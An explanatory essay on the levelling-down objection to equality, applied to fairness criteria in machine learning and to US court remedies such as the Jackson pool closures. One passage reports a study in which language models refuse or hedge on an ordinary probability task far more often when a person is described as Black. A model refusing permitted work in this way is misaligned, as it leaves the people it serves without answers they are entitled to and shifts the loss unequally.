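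Parfit calls statement 3 the Person-affecting Claim, and Temkin calls it the Slogan. Temkin thinks that it gives the objection most of its force, and that a critic who gives it up has little left except an insistent denial that equality is valuable in itself. Parfit thinks that the claim is less convincing than the objection and so can't strengthen it. Parfit's view plausibly describes how people react, since someone can be certain that blinding the sighted would be in no way good without having any general theory of what makes outcomes better. But the objection gives telic egalitarians who don't share that reaction no reason to change their minds. Parfit himself judged that the objection has great force but is not decisive.

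### Must an outcome be better for somebody?

Temkin replies by rejecting statement 3, using examples that have nothing to do with equality. One of them comes from Parfit's work on future generations. A generation can use up its resources and have children now, or it can conserve resources and have children a few years later. The later children would be better off, but they would be different people. Suppose that the children born under either policy would have lives worth living. If the parents use up the resources, they gain, and their children can't complain, since under the other policy they would never have existed. So the wasteful policy is worse for nobody, but most people still think it is the worse policy.

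A defender of statement 3 can restrict it to cases in which the same people exist either way. Levelling down is such a case, so the levelling-down objection would survive. Temkin therefore adds an example that the restriction doesn't exclude. He compares two afterlives. In one, the saints fare well and the sinners fare badly. In the other, the saints fare just as well, but the sinners fare even better than the saints. The second is better for the sinners and worse for no one, but anyone who thinks people should fare as they deserve will say it is worse in at least one respect.

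Broome replied that the second afterlife is worse for the saints, because suffering an injustice is bad for them. Temkin doubts this, since the saints might be in a separate heaven and never hear about the sinners, or might be pleased for them. He adds that if Broome is right and injustice can be bad for people who never notice it, an egalitarian can say that undeserved inequality is bad in the same way for those who have less. Statement 3 would then be safe, but statement 2 would be in doubt, and the objection needs both.

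To get a cleaner example, Parfit leaves out the saints, since comparing them with sinners is too close to the question at issue. He asks whether it would have been better if Hitler had suffered for what he did, without anyone's knowing. He thinks not, because he doubts that people have the kind of free will that would make them deserve to suffer. As he notices, he does not reject retribution merely because it would have benefited no one. If "it benefits no one" is too weak to settle the question about punishment, it is hard to see why it should settle the question about equality.

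These arguments show that statement 3 needs a defence. They don't show that equality is one of the things that can make an outcome better without benefiting anybody, though Temkin believes it is. He says that a world in which only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world in which everyone is, but he adds that nobody should blind anyone, because equality "is not all that matters".

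### Giving equality less weight

Suppose an egalitarian scores an outcome by taking the average of the two groups' levels and subtracting a penalty for inequality, w times the gap between them. If w is 0.4, (100, 50) scores 75 − 20 = 55 and (50, 50) scores 50, so levelling down makes things worse overall. This is true whenever w is below one half, because lowering the better-off group to close a gap of g reduces the average by g/2 but reduces the penalty by only w × g.

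Parfit calls people with this sort of view Moderates. He shows that their concern for equality can be significant even if it never justifies levelling down, which critics sometimes deny. With the same weight of 0.4, (100, 200) scores 110 and is better than (100, 100), which scores 100, but (70, 200) scores only 83. A Moderate would therefore oppose moving from (100, 100) to (70, 200), even though the worse-off group would lose 30 and the better-off group would gain 100. When nobody loses, more inequality always comes with more benefit, and the two grow roughly together, but when the worse-off group loses, inequality grows faster than the total benefit.

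A Moderate still has to agree that levelling down is better in one respect, since the penalty falls from 20 to zero. Some people reply that only a theory's overall verdicts matter, but Parfit (2012) rejects this because a moral theory can also be mistaken about which facts make an outcome better or worse. That seems fair, since a theory that counted cruelty as slightly good, but always outweighed by something else, would reach the right verdicts and still be wrong about cruelty.

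The philosophers Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen go further and deny that the principle of equality supports levelling down at all. They argue for a *common-good* conception of equality, on which the principle itself gives us reason to prefer states in which everyone is better off to states in which everyone is worse off. They reason that people care about equal shares because what they are sharing is good for them.

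A simple version of the idea measures how far people fall short of the best equal share available. Suppose redistribution could put everyone at 75. At (100, 50), the worse-off group falls short by 25, and at (50, 50) both groups do. Levelling down therefore brings no one closer to 75 and puts more people below it. If nothing can be transferred, the best equal share is 50 and the two outcomes tie, so levelling down is still no improvement. At (0, 0), everyone falls short of whatever equal share was available, so on this measure uniform mistreatment is itself a failure of equality.

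A critic could say that this just adds well-being to equality and calls the sum "equality". The answer depends on whether well-being and equality come from one concern, as Christiano and Braynen think, or are separate concerns, as in the Moderate's score.

### Priority and sufficiency

Parfit offered the *Priority View* as an alternative for people persuaded by the objection. On this view, benefiting people matters more the worse off they are, and how they compare with others doesn't matter in itself. He compared being worse off to living at high altitude, where people find it harder to breathe but would find it just as hard if nobody lived lower down.

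One way to represent the view is to add up the square roots of people's levels. A gain of 10 then adds about 3.2 to the total for someone at 0 and about 0.5 for someone at 100. If we take one person from each group, with levels of 100 and 50, the total is 17.1. Lowering the better-off person to 50 reduces the total to 14.1 and improves no part of it. Uniform mistreatment is bad on this view because everyone is at a low level, so it would be just as bad for each person if the others were thriving.

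Temkin credits the philosopher Ingmar Persson with an argument that limits how prioritarians can criticize egalitarians. Prioritarians think that giving 10 units of benefit to a badly off person improves the world more than giving 10 units to a well-off person, even though both people benefit equally. So they too believe that the value of an outcome depends on something besides how much people benefit. They escape the levelling-down objection itself, but they can't easily criticize egalitarians by arguing that only effects on people matter.

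Crisp (2003), in *Equality, priority, and compassion*, accepts the objection to equality but thinks that the Priority View also goes wrong, for instance by favouring small benefits for people who are already well off over substantial benefits for others. *Sufficientarianism* avoids this by holding that what matters is whether people have enough. (It has no connection with the statistical criterion called sufficiency.) Whether a sufficientarian objects to a change depends on where the line for "enough" is drawn. If the line is at 60, moving from (100, 50) to (50, 50) doubles the number of people who have too little. If the line is at 40, everyone has enough before and after, so a strict sufficientarian has no objection.

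The rule of making the worst-off group as well off as possible has a similar gap. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, asks whether fairness should mean giving everyone an equal probability of a benefit or minimizing the harms to the least advantaged. Under the second option, going from (100, 50) to (0, 0) is clearly worse. But the worst-off group is at 50 in both (100, 50) and (50, 50), so the rule alone ranks them as equally good. Parfit found that John Rawls, whose difference principle gives priority to the worst-off group, answered this case in three inconsistent ways, ranking the unequal outcome as worse than the equal one, as just as good, and as better. Parfit thought the last was Rawls's real view. That view requires a tie-breaker that favors benefiting the next group up when nothing more can be done for the worst-off.

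### Is parity a duty rather than a goal?

Critics have brought the levelling-down objection against statistical parity and similar criteria, and Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, accuse the field of "strict egalitarianism by default". The philosopher Sune Holm offers defenders of these criteria a reply by interpreting them as a form of *deontic* egalitarianism. Deontic egalitarians think that people sometimes have a duty to treat others equally, often because justice requires it, but they don't think that unequal outcomes are bad in themselves. They therefore don't have to say that (50, 50) is in any way better than (100, 50).

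The reading fits how people use parity, which is to test how one decision maker treats the people subject to its decisions. Parfit notes that on the telic view it is natural to regret that Inca peasants were worse off than people today, although the two groups never met and nobody now can do anything about it. No one applies parity in that way. Parity also permits great inequality among individuals. When a college admits 40% of each group, 400 of every 1,000 applicants get a place and 600 get nothing. That might satisfy someone worried about the college favouring one group over another, but it would hardly satisfy someone who thought inequality between people was bad in itself.

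Whether the deontic reading escapes the objection depends on what the duty is. Suppose it is a duty to select from each group at the same rate. A college that admits 50% of group A and 30% of group B then violates it. If the college can't admit more people from group B, it can comply only by turning away people from group A, which harms some applicants and helps none. The original objection was that equality can make a pointless loss like this count as an improvement. On the deontic reading, the college doesn't have to see the loss as an improvement, but it can do its duty only by causing it, which is not much better.

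Parfit describes narrower versions that avoid this. A deontic egalitarian can hold that there is a reason to remove an inequality only when doing so benefits the people who are worse off, or that the worse-off have a claim to be raised to the level of the others but no claim that the others be brought down. On either version, the applicants from group B have a complaint if the college could have admitted more of them, and turning away people from group A doesn't address it. Both principles are attractive, but neither is statistical parity. Admission rates of 50% and 30% violate the equation whatever the college could have done for group B, while rates of 30% for both groups, or zero for both, satisfy it. So Holm's reading can defend the moral concern behind parity against the objection if the duty includes a condition about who benefits, but it can't defend the equation on its own.

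The deontic reading also gives little basis for objecting to a college that has never admitted anyone. Parfit describes comparative fairness as the idea that goods given to some people should be given to all, and a college that admits nobody meets that condition.

### Unfair, or bad in some other way?

The views differ on whether refusing everyone is unfair. In the table, the refusal is assumed to be uniform mistreatment, so everyone could have had something better, and unfairness includes injustice to the people refused.

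| View | Is it unfair? | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-comparative justice (Feinberg) | Yes, to those who were due something better | They did not get their due |
| Proportional claims (Broome) | No | Claims go unsatisfied, which is a separate wrong |
| Proportional claims plus absolute fairness | Yes | Claims go unsatisfied, which is part of unfairness |
| Relational equality (Anderson) | Yes, if it leaves people subordinate | Some people have others at their mercy |
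| Telic equality | No | Nothing, unless well-being matters too |
| Common-good equality (Christiano and Braynen) | Yes | Everyone has less than the best equal share |
| Deontic equality | No | Nothing, unless there is also a duty to provide the good |
| Priority View | No | People are badly off, and helping them matters more for that reason |
| Sufficientarianism | Not by comparison with others | People have less than enough |

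Someone who accepts one of the "no" answers can keep statistical parity as a test of fairness between groups and object to the refusal on other grounds. The "yes" answers imply that parity is incomplete as a test of fairness, so anyone who accepts one must also explain what people are due, what was available to share, or who has power over whom.

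## Why does training for parity often lower the better-off group?

Levelling down can happen even if nobody values equality for its own sake. A developer only has to search for the most accurate rule that satisfies statistical parity. Parity requires the groups to have the same rate but does not specify what that rate should be, so it depends on which rule is most accurate. This shared rate is often lower than the better-off group's previous rate.

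### How the goal sets the rate

Suppose the college can tell who is qualified. As before, admitting a qualified applicant is worth 1 and admitting an unqualified one is worth −c. Without parity, the college admits the 300 qualified applicants in group A (50% of the group) and the 120 in group B (30%), for a total value of 420. Under parity, it must admit both groups at the same rate, and it takes the qualified applicants in each group first.

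Raising the admission rate helps the college up to 30%, because everyone it admits is qualified, and hurts it above 50%, because everyone it adds is unqualified. Between 30% and 50%, each extra percentage point adds six qualified people from group A and four unqualified people from group B. The college gains 6 and loses 4c, so it does better by raising the rate if c is below 1.5 and by lowering it if c is above 1.5.

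| Rate for both groups | Admitted from A | Admitted from B | Value if c = 1 | Value if c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 180 | 120 | 300 | 300 |
| 40% | 240 | 160 | 320 | 280 |
| 50% | 300 | 200 | 340 | 260 |

If c is 1, which amounts to maximizing accuracy, the best rate is 50%. Group A keeps its 300 places and group B goes from 120 to 200. If c is 2, the best rate is 30%. Group A drops from 300 places to 180, and group B stays at 120. This is levelling down in the strict sense, because 120 qualified people lose their places and nobody gains one.

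Group sizes also matter. Suppose group A had 400 applicants and group B had 600, with the same base rates. Admitting an extra percentage point of each group would then add four qualified people and six unqualified ones, so a college that maximized accuracy would choose 30% instead of 50%. With perfect information, the most accurate parity rule gives both groups the base rate of the larger one, so the better-off group loses places if it is the minority.

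### When the files leave doubt

Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, worked out the best rules for a decision maker who knows only each person's probability of having the property sought. They wrote about judges who decide which defendants to detain before trial, but the result applies equally to a college. If an applicant's file gives them a probability p of being qualified, admitting them is worth p − (1 − p)c on average. Without parity, the college should therefore admit everyone whose p is at least

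c / (1 + c)

which is one half if c is 1 and two-thirds if c is 2.

Under parity, the best rule ranks each group separately and admits the same top share of each, which usually means a different cut-off for each group. The college should keep raising the share until the next people it would admit are, on average, only just worth admitting. Of every ten extra people, six come from group A and four from group B, so the two cut-offs satisfy

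0.6 × (cut-off for A) + 0.4 × (cut-off for B) = c / (1 + c)

The average of the two cut-offs has to equal the single cut-off the college would use without parity. Unless that cut-off already produced equal rates, one group now faces a stricter standard and loses places, while the other faces a more lenient one and gains some. This result depends on Corbett-Davies and colleagues' assumption that people's probabilities spread over the whole range without bunching at any value. With perfect information every probability is 0 or 1, which is why the college could lower group A's rate without changing group B's.

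Suppose the probabilities in group A are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and those in group B from 0 to 60%. The base rates are still 50% and 30%.

| c | Probability needed without parity | Rates without parity (A, B) | Best rate for both under parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50%, 17% | 40% |
| 2 | 67% | 33%, 0% | 21% |
| 6 | 86% | 14%, 0% | 0% |

When c is 1 or 2, group A loses places and group B gains them. When c is 6, the best rule refuses everyone. The strongest applicants in group A are almost certainly qualified, but the college can't admit the top 1% of group A without also admitting the top 1% of group B, whose probability is about 60%. On average the people it adds have a probability of at most 84%, and it needs 86%. Parity costs 86 people in group A their places, and the college ends up with a constant rule. (This example departs from the theorem's assumption, because nobody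 in group B has a probability above 60%. If both groups' probabilities covered the whole range, the shared rate could become very low but would not reach zero.)

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also tested the rules on records of 3,377 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with the total share detained fixed at 30%. A single cut-off for everyone would detain 40% of black defendants and 18% of white defendants. Parity would detain 30% of each, which leaves white defendants, the better-off group, worse off than under the single cut-off. About 17% of the people detained under parity would have gone free under the single cut-off, and the researchers estimated that violent crime by released defendants would be 9% higher under parity. Because the total is fixed, a black defendant goes free for each additional white defendant detained. This isn't levelling down in the strict sense, since one group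 gains. If the total isn't fixed, favourable decisions can become scarcer overall, as *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found for one advertising system.

A higher selection rate doesn't always help the people selected. For example, a borrower who gets a loan they can't repay may be worse off than one who was refused. In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) warn that equalizing rates often means treating low-risk people in one group as high-risk and high-risk people in another as low-risk, which can harm members of every group.

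### Penalties for unequal rates

Many training methods reward a program for accuracy and penalize it for the gap between groups, rather than requiring exact parity. Lowering group A's rate by one point reduces the gap as much as raising group B's rate by one point, so training will favor whichever change loses less accuracy.

Mittelstadt and colleagues say levelling down happens because a classifier is more confident about some people than others, and reversing its least confident decisions reduces accuracy very little. If c is 1, refusing an applicant with a 51% chance of being qualified, or admitting one with a 49% chance, barely reduces the value of the college's decisions. Both groups have applicants like these, so the college can reduce the gap with the least loss of value by refusing some people from group A and admitting some from group B. In the example with evenly spread probabilities,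 this loses about 19. Keeping group A at 50% and raising group B to match would lose about 27, because the college would have to admit people with much lower chances of being qualified.

Methods that don't explicitly set cut-offs seem to behave similarly. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite work by Michael Lohaus and others, who found that various methods for enforcing parity produced statistically indistinguishable decisions about individuals.

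Whether a fairness penalty lowers the better-off group's acceptance rate depends on how it measures unfairness. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) study a lender that minimizes a weighted sum of its own losses and a measure of unfairness. If unfairness is the gap between the groups' losses, which includes parity as a special case, the best rule can lower the better-off group's rate. If unfairness is the loss of whichever group is worse off, giving fairness more weight never lowers any group's rate, because refusing people in the better-off group doesn't reduce the penalty.

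The model also includes what happens to borrowers after the decision, since a loan can improve their prospects or leave them with debts. If applicants become less qualified over time, a lender that judges itself by accuracy can appear to improve, because people who will almost certainly default are easy to classify correctly.

### What the fairness toolkits did

To test whether this happens in practice, Mittelstadt and colleagues ran standard examples from two widely used fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. For Fairlearn, they followed the introductory guide, which uses the Adult dataset, a set of American census records often used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They allowed somewhat more complex models than the guide does, so that the models could treat men and women differently, and ran the code once for each of three fairness criteria.

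Enforcing parity raised women's selection rate and lowered men's. Equalizing recall also raised recall for women and lowered it for men. Women started with the higher true negative rate, which is the share of people without the property whom the model correctly rejects, and equalizing that rate lowered theirs. An AI Fairness 360 example that gives some training records more weight than others showed the same pattern. (This run used German credit data according to the paper's text, but Adult according to the figure's caption.) Some of the toolkit's other examples failed to reduce the gap even on the training data.

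In all these runs, one group's rate fell while the other's rose, so the runs don't show that the loss was pointless. Mittelstadt and colleagues acknowledge this, and they later show that the software could have raised women's rate to equal men's without lowering men's, by setting a minimum rate for each group. Parity therefore didn't require lowering men's rate, though the rule that avoided doing so was less accurate.

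A user of the software could easily miss the loss, because fairness reports usually give only the gap between the two groups' rates, not the rates themselves.

In another experiment, Mittelstadt and colleagues used a third program, AutoGluon-Fair, to find the best available combinations of accuracy and parity on the Adult training data. The men's rate fell steadily as the gap narrowed. When the gap reached zero, the classifier made the same prediction for everyone. Predicting a low income for everyone is correct more than 75% of the time, because most people in the data have a negative label.

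Arithmetic may partly explain the collapse at the very end. Suppose one group has 601 people and the other 400. Unless the college uses lotteries, it can admit both groups at exactly the same rate only by following a constant rule, admitting everybody or nobody, but tolerating a gap of a fraction of a percentage point allows many useful rules. In a later comparison in the same paper, ordinary training for parity still gives women a higher rate than they had before. So the experiment is good evidence that parity lowers the better-off group, but weaker evidence that developers who aim for approximate parity will end up with a constant rule.

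Mittelstadt and colleagues call the general pattern "strict egalitarianism by default". Few developers care only about equality, but their tools measure fairness only as a gap, so any reduction in the gap can count as progress, even one that helps nobody. The term describes the fairness measures better than the training methods as a whole. A strict egalitarian would have no preference between admitting 30% of each group and admitting 50%, but training also aims for accuracy, which favors one rate over the other.

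They argue that levelling down is especially hard to defend when the groups aren't competing for anything. In their example, an imaginary system that predicts lung cancer has lower recall for Black patients than for white patients. Its developers first raise recall for Black patients by classifying more doubtful cases as high-risk, until the extra false alarms become unacceptable. They could close the rest of the gap by classifying fewer white patients as high-risk. More white patients' cancers would then go undetected, and no Black patient would be any better off. (If follow-up scans were scarce, the white patients' scans could go to Black patients, but recall itself isn't something that one group uses up.)

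### Methods that make every group worse

In all the toolkit runs, the worse-off group at least gained. Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that it may not if the program can't identify which group people belong to, or if its developers never check its errors on new data. The gap may then shrink because the program has become worse for everyone.

Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022), in *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, found this in programs that label photographs. They tested existing fairness methods on CelebA, a large collection of celebrity photographs, grouping people by whether the data label them as male. The methods included showing the program more examples of under-represented people, penalizing unequal errors and adding synthetic images. Compared with the same kind of program without a fairness method, all of these methods lowered accuracy for both groups, and all but one lowered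 recall.

A large neural network can label all its training photographs correctly. Its recall on them is then 100% for both groups, so a penalty for unequal recall has no effect. On new photographs, the network makes more mistakes for one group than for the other. Anything that makes it less reliable overall can narrow this gap, because a classifier that guesses at random or always gives the same answer has equal recall for both groups.

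These methods aimed for equal error rates rather than parity, and Zietlow and colleagues say their analysis may not apply to parity. Their caution seems right, because a program that labels every training photograph correctly can still violate parity, and a parity penalty would then affect its training.

One method creates new training images by blending similar photographs, and can create more for the group on which the program currently performs worst. With 10,000 training images and two groups, it raised the worst-off group's accuracy from 85.7% to 85.9% but widened the gap in recall, the usual measure of fairness, from 23 to 25 percentage points. The gain was larger with 160,000 images and four groups, defined by sex and by the correct label. Accuracy for the worst-off group rose from 62% to 68%, the gap in recall fell from 22 to 12 points, and overall accuracy fell by less than two points.

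Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, looked for similar losses in decisions based on American census data. Tomar studied four yes/no predictions, including income and employment, across different years, states and random seeds. A method counted as an improvement if it narrowed a gap in selection or error rates between races or between the sexes by at least one percentage point, compared with ordinary training. Tomar then checked subgroups defined by both race and sex, such as black women. An improvement failed this check if the gap among the subgroups grew by at least one point, or if accuracy in the worst-off subgroup fell by at least half a point.

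| | Share of improvements that failed the check |
|---|---|
| All methods | 69.9% |
| Separate cut-offs chosen to satisfy equalized odds | 94.2% |
| All other methods together | 46.9% |
| Ordinary training, repeated with a different random seed | 55.0% |

The last row is the baseline. Retraining without a fairness method can appear to narrow one gap and make a subgroup worse off. Almost all the excess over this baseline came from the separate cut-offs, and the other methods together did no worse than the baseline. The separate cut-offs lowered accuracy by 13.3 percentage points both overall and in the worst-off subgroup. Tomar concludes that this method levelled everyone down rather than shifting harm onto one subgroup.

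Equalized odds in particular can be expected to cause losses. If the files are less informative about one group, no rule can achieve low error rates for it, and equalized odds requires the other groups' error rates to be just as high. But two details make the 94.2% less alarming. First, the cut-offs were chosen for *balanced accuracy*, which gives equal weight to mistakes about people with and without the property sought, however many there are of each. By that measure the losses were smaller, at 5.7 points for the population and 3.2 for the worst-off subgroup. Second, only 1.7% of the method's improvements kept accuracy within one point of ordinary training, and 61.7% of those failed the check, which is not clearly different from the 55.0% baseline. An auditor who refused to accept large losses of accuracy would have rejected nearly all the harmful cases.

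### A benchmark of fairness without harm

Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026) made such losses the main test in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*. Their benchmark, NH-Fair, compares bias-mitigation methods with ordinary training on seven image datasets, including faces, skin lesions and birds. It requires that no group do worse than under ordinary training. The researchers first tuned the ordinary models carefully to make the comparison demanding.

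For each method and set of images, they first looked for a version that improved results for both groups. If there was none, they looked for one that improved results for the worse-off group and worsened them for the better-off group. They accepted a version that worsened results for both only if they found neither. They chose the versions using one part of the data and tested them on another. The 90 test results divide as follows.

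| Compared with ordinary training | Results |
|---|---|
| Both groups did better | 29 |
| Better-off group did worse, worse-off group did better | 9 |
| Both groups did worse | 39 |
| Better-off group did better, worse-off group did worse | 13 |

Both groups did worse in 43% of the benchmark's results, although the selection procedure was designed to avoid this. Lowering only the better-off group, as the toolkits did on the Adult data, was the least common outcome. The two findings don't conflict, because the benchmark measures how accurately a model labels or ranks people in each group, while the main toolkit result is about selection rates.

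A model's parity score can improve while its accuracy falls for both groups. MCDP is a method that penalizes differences between groups during training. When the task was to recognize wavy hair in CelebA and the groups were men and women, MCDP raised the parity score from 67 to 93, where higher is fairer. But accuracy fell by nearly seven percentage points for the group that was labeled less accurately and by about six for the other, so the gap in accuracy grew slightly.

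The most reliable method, RandAugment, wasn't designed for fairness. It randomly distorts the training images so that a program learns to cope with more variety. Both groups did better with it on all seven sets of images, which fits Zietlow and colleagues' view that the underlying problem is poor performance on new images. No other method consistently helped both groups, but RandAugment also widened the gap between them on five of the seven sets, so a developer who looked only at the gap would usually have rejected it.

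The benchmark also includes a model that seems to give every photograph the same answer. Tan and colleagues tested CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions, on photographs labelled by whether a face is visible. Without any training for the task, CLIP scored about 99 for both parity and equalized odds, higher than the ordinary trained model, but its accuracy was only 33%. One of the two labels applies to about a third of the photographs, so a program that gave every photograph that label would be right about as often. A version of CLIP adjusted to reduce bias scored slightly higher on both fairness measures, also with 33% accuracy.

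### Language models with balanced but uninformative answers

A language model can also appear unbiased because its answers have little to do with the questions. *Beyond Bias Scores* (2025) calls this "vacuous neutrality" and looks for it in small language models. Each test question offers an answer that fits a stereotype, one that goes against it, and "unknown". A common score compares how often a model picks the stereotyped answer with how often it picks the opposite.

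The small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct chose option A on 6,779 of 6,863 questions (99%) about social and economic status. Its answers looked almost perfectly neutral, with 2,326 stereotyped and 2,425 anti-stereotyped. This balance came from the test, because the three kinds of answer appeared under A about equally often.

The same habit gave very different results on other topics. The model also chose A for nearly every question about disability, which produced 1,077 stereotyped answers and only 7 anti-stereotyped ones. On age, the figures were 1,750 and 681. A model that always chooses the same letter can therefore seem neutral or heavily biased depending on the order of the options. By contrast, a college that refuses everyone satisfies parity however its applicants are grouped.

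Another small model, Llama3.2-3B-Instruct, used all three letters and was even more balanced on social and economic status, with 3,045 stereotyped answers and 3,032 anti-stereotyped ones. But it answered "unknown" only 786 times, when that was the right answer to about half the questions. Many of its answers were therefore baseless guesses about people, split about evenly between the two directions.

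Larger models more often avoid bias by declining to answer. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) measures the downside of this with a guessing game about two urns, in which probability theory determines exactly how much a person's report should count. The models increasingly refused or hedged when a prompt mentioned a protected attribute such as race. At the extreme, they declined to assess a report 46% of the time when the prompt described the person making it as Black, compared with 9% when it described the person as white.

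When the models did assess the reports, they gave slightly more trust to people described as Black. An evaluation that counted only completed answers would therefore miss the main disadvantage, that the models refused to assess so many of those people's reports. Counting refusals would show a gap of 37 percentage points. A developer could close this gap by training the models to assess more reports from people described as Black, or by training them to refuse to assess 46% of everyone's reports.

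## What has happened when a demand for equality was met by giving everyone less?

When someone proves that they got less than others because of their race or sex, courts and governments can either give them what the others have or take it away from the others. American judges have generally treated both as acceptable ways to restore equality. A developer who wants to close a gap between groups has the same choice.

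### The swimming pools of Jackson

In 1962, Jackson, Mississippi, ran five public swimming pools, four for white people and one for black people. Black residents sued, and a federal court ruled that enforced segregation of the city's recreational facilities was unconstitutional. The city then desegregated its parks, auditoriums, golf courses and zoo, but in 1963 it gave up its lease on one pool and closed the other four. Another group of black residents sued to make the city reopen the pools to everybody.

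In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the residents and upheld the pool closures by five votes to four. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that nothing in the Constitution or federal law required a city to run swimming pools, and that Jackson was not admitting one race while excluding the other. The residents argued that the city had closed the pools to avoid integration, but the majority held that a law does not violate equal protection solely because of the motives of the people who voted for it.

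This reasoning compares the races as statistical parity does. After the city closed its pools, the share of each race that could use one was zero.

The equality also covered only the pools that the city ran. The YMCA, which owned the leased pool, kept it open for white people only. The city sold the pool in the black neighbourhood to the YMCA, and black residents boycotted it. The YMCA then sold it to a mainly black college, which opened it to students and their guests. Justice William Douglas, who dissented, said the closures probably hurt the poor more than the rich. An auditor who counted everyone with somewhere to swim might therefore have found a gap that would not appear in an audit of city services.

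The majority accepted that a closure can be a sham. The Court had earlier ruled against a Virginia county that closed its public schools to avoid desegregation while the state and the county helped pay for "private" schools that admitted only white children. But the majority found no evidence that Jackson was funding or controlling either of the pools that stayed open.

Justice Byron White wrote the main dissent. He and two colleagues argued that treating both races alike was no defence, because closing the pools expressed an official view that black people were unfit to share them with white people. They also thought the closures would deter future lawsuits, since anyone who challenged segregation would risk losing the facility.

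The dissenters doubted the city's stated reasons for closing the pools, which were that integrated pools would be unsafe and lose money. The only evidence was the officials' own predictions. The city had already accepted combined losses of about $11,700 a year on three of the pools to keep prices low. After the closures, it kept paying to maintain two empty pools in white neighbourhoods. The dissenters would have treated a well-documented closure for financial reasons differently, so they objected to the city's motive, not to the loss of swimming itself.

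Two justices in the majority raised practical concerns. Chief Justice Warren Burger feared that cities would open fewer facilities if they could never close one once it had opened. Justice Harry Blackmun was disturbed by the suggestion that Jackson might have to run its pools indefinitely, whatever the cost, just because it had once segregated them. These concerns are reasonable and support letting cities close pools for ordinary reasons, but they don't show that a city should be free to close its pools because a court has ordered it to desegregate them.

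Eisenberg (1986) writes in *Palmer v. Thompson 402 U.S. 217 (1971)* that two later decisions, in 1976 and 1977, undermined the majority's view that motive is irrelevant. Considering motive would help in a case like Jackson's, but not when a city refuses people a service for a non-racial reason, however bad.

### Equal treatment without the benefit

Robert Mathews retired from the US Postal Service in November 1977 and applied for a Social Security benefit as the husband of an insured worker. He qualified for $153.30 a month, but a new law deducted his $573 government pension from it, leaving him nothing. Congress had exempted people who retired within five years and would have qualified under the rules of January 1977. Those rules required husbands, but not wives, to prove that they depended on their spouse for half their support, so a woman in the same position would have kept the whole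 benefit.

Congress had also specified that if a court found the exemption unconstitutional, nobody would get it. Mathews could therefore win his case and still receive nothing. The trial judge called this provision an "adroit attempt" to discourage people from suing and ruled it invalid.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984). The justices agreed that Mathews could sue even though he could not gain any money, because he had a right to equal treatment, not to a particular amount. They reasoned that discrimination can cause harm unrelated to money, for instance by marking people as inferior, and that withdrawing the benefit from the favoured group could end that harm.

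If they are right, levelling down can benefit the people who were already worse off by removing an insult. This partly answers the objection that levelling down is better for nobody, but only if the withdrawal ends the insult. In Jackson, the dissenters thought the withdrawal repeated it.

Nobody lost a benefit in Mathews's case. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the exemption because it protected women and dependent men who had planned their retirement around the old rules. By then Congress had changed the law for people who became eligible to retire from July 1983. The new law applied the deduction to men and women alike, but reduced it to two-thirds of the pension.

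In *Sessions v. Morales-Santana* (2017), by contrast, the U.S. Supreme Court found discrimination and remedied it by levelling down. The case concerned children born abroad to one American parent and one foreign parent. When Luis Ramón Morales-Santana was born in the Dominican Republic in 1962, an unmarried American father could pass on his citizenship only if he had lived in the United States for ten years, at least five of them after the age of 14. An unmarried American mother needed one year. Morales-Santana's father missed the five-year requirement by 20 days because he had left Puerto Rico shortly before he turned 19. His son moved to the United States at 13 and lived there for decades before the government tried to deport him because of criminal convictions.

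Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the Court, traced the different requirements for unmarried mothers and fathers to an old assumption that unmarried fathers care little about their children, and held that the difference violated equal protection. An appeals court had granted Morales-Santana citizenship under the shorter requirement for mothers. The Supreme Court instead extended the longer requirement, which Congress had since reduced to five years, to unmarried mothers of children born in the future. Morales-Santana did not get citizenship, and some of those children would not be citizens at birth, though they would have been under the shorter requirement.

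Ginsburg acknowledged that courts ordinarily extend a benefit to the people excluded from it. But she thought the choice between extending a benefit and removing it depends on what the legislature would have wanted, and here the favourable treatment was an exception to a general rule. Married parents also had to meet the longer requirement, so extending the exception to unmarried fathers would have left married couples worse off than unmarried ones. Congress had also considered a one-year rule for all such parents in 1952 and not adopted it.

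This is a sensible way for judges to avoid writing a new citizenship law. Its weakness as a protection against discrimination is that the legislature that discriminated also determines the remedy. If the legislature granted the benefit reluctantly, a successful claim is more likely to end the benefit than to extend it.

A footnote in the opinion describes an earlier group of cases in which this happened. Some states had laws that guaranteed a minimum wage, premium pay, rest breaks or lunch breaks only to women. When people challenged these laws as sex discrimination, most courts struck them down, taking the protections away from women instead of extending them to men, partly because of what extension would have cost employers.

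Thomas (2019), in *Leveling Down Gender Equality*, argues that courts in sex discrimination cases should start from a strong presumption in favour of extending the benefit to those who were denied it, rather than taking it away from everyone. Thomas bases this partly on the right to a meaningful remedy. Someone who wins a lawsuit but gets nothing has some reason to doubt that they had such a right.

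### When withdrawal is an insult

The legal scholar Deborah Brake (2004) argues in *When Equality Leaves Everyone Worse Off* that courts have been too ready to accept levelling down. To tell acceptable withdrawals from unacceptable ones, she proposes asking what a withdrawal expresses and whether it is compatible with showing equal concern for everyone. On her account, levelling down can be a strategy for preserving social hierarchy, and it can leave the harm done by the original discrimination in place.

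Jackson is the obvious example. If the city was saying in 1962 that white people should not have to swim with black people, it was still saying so when it closed the pools to everyone a year later. Black and white residents then had the same access to the pools, but the relationship between the races had not changed.

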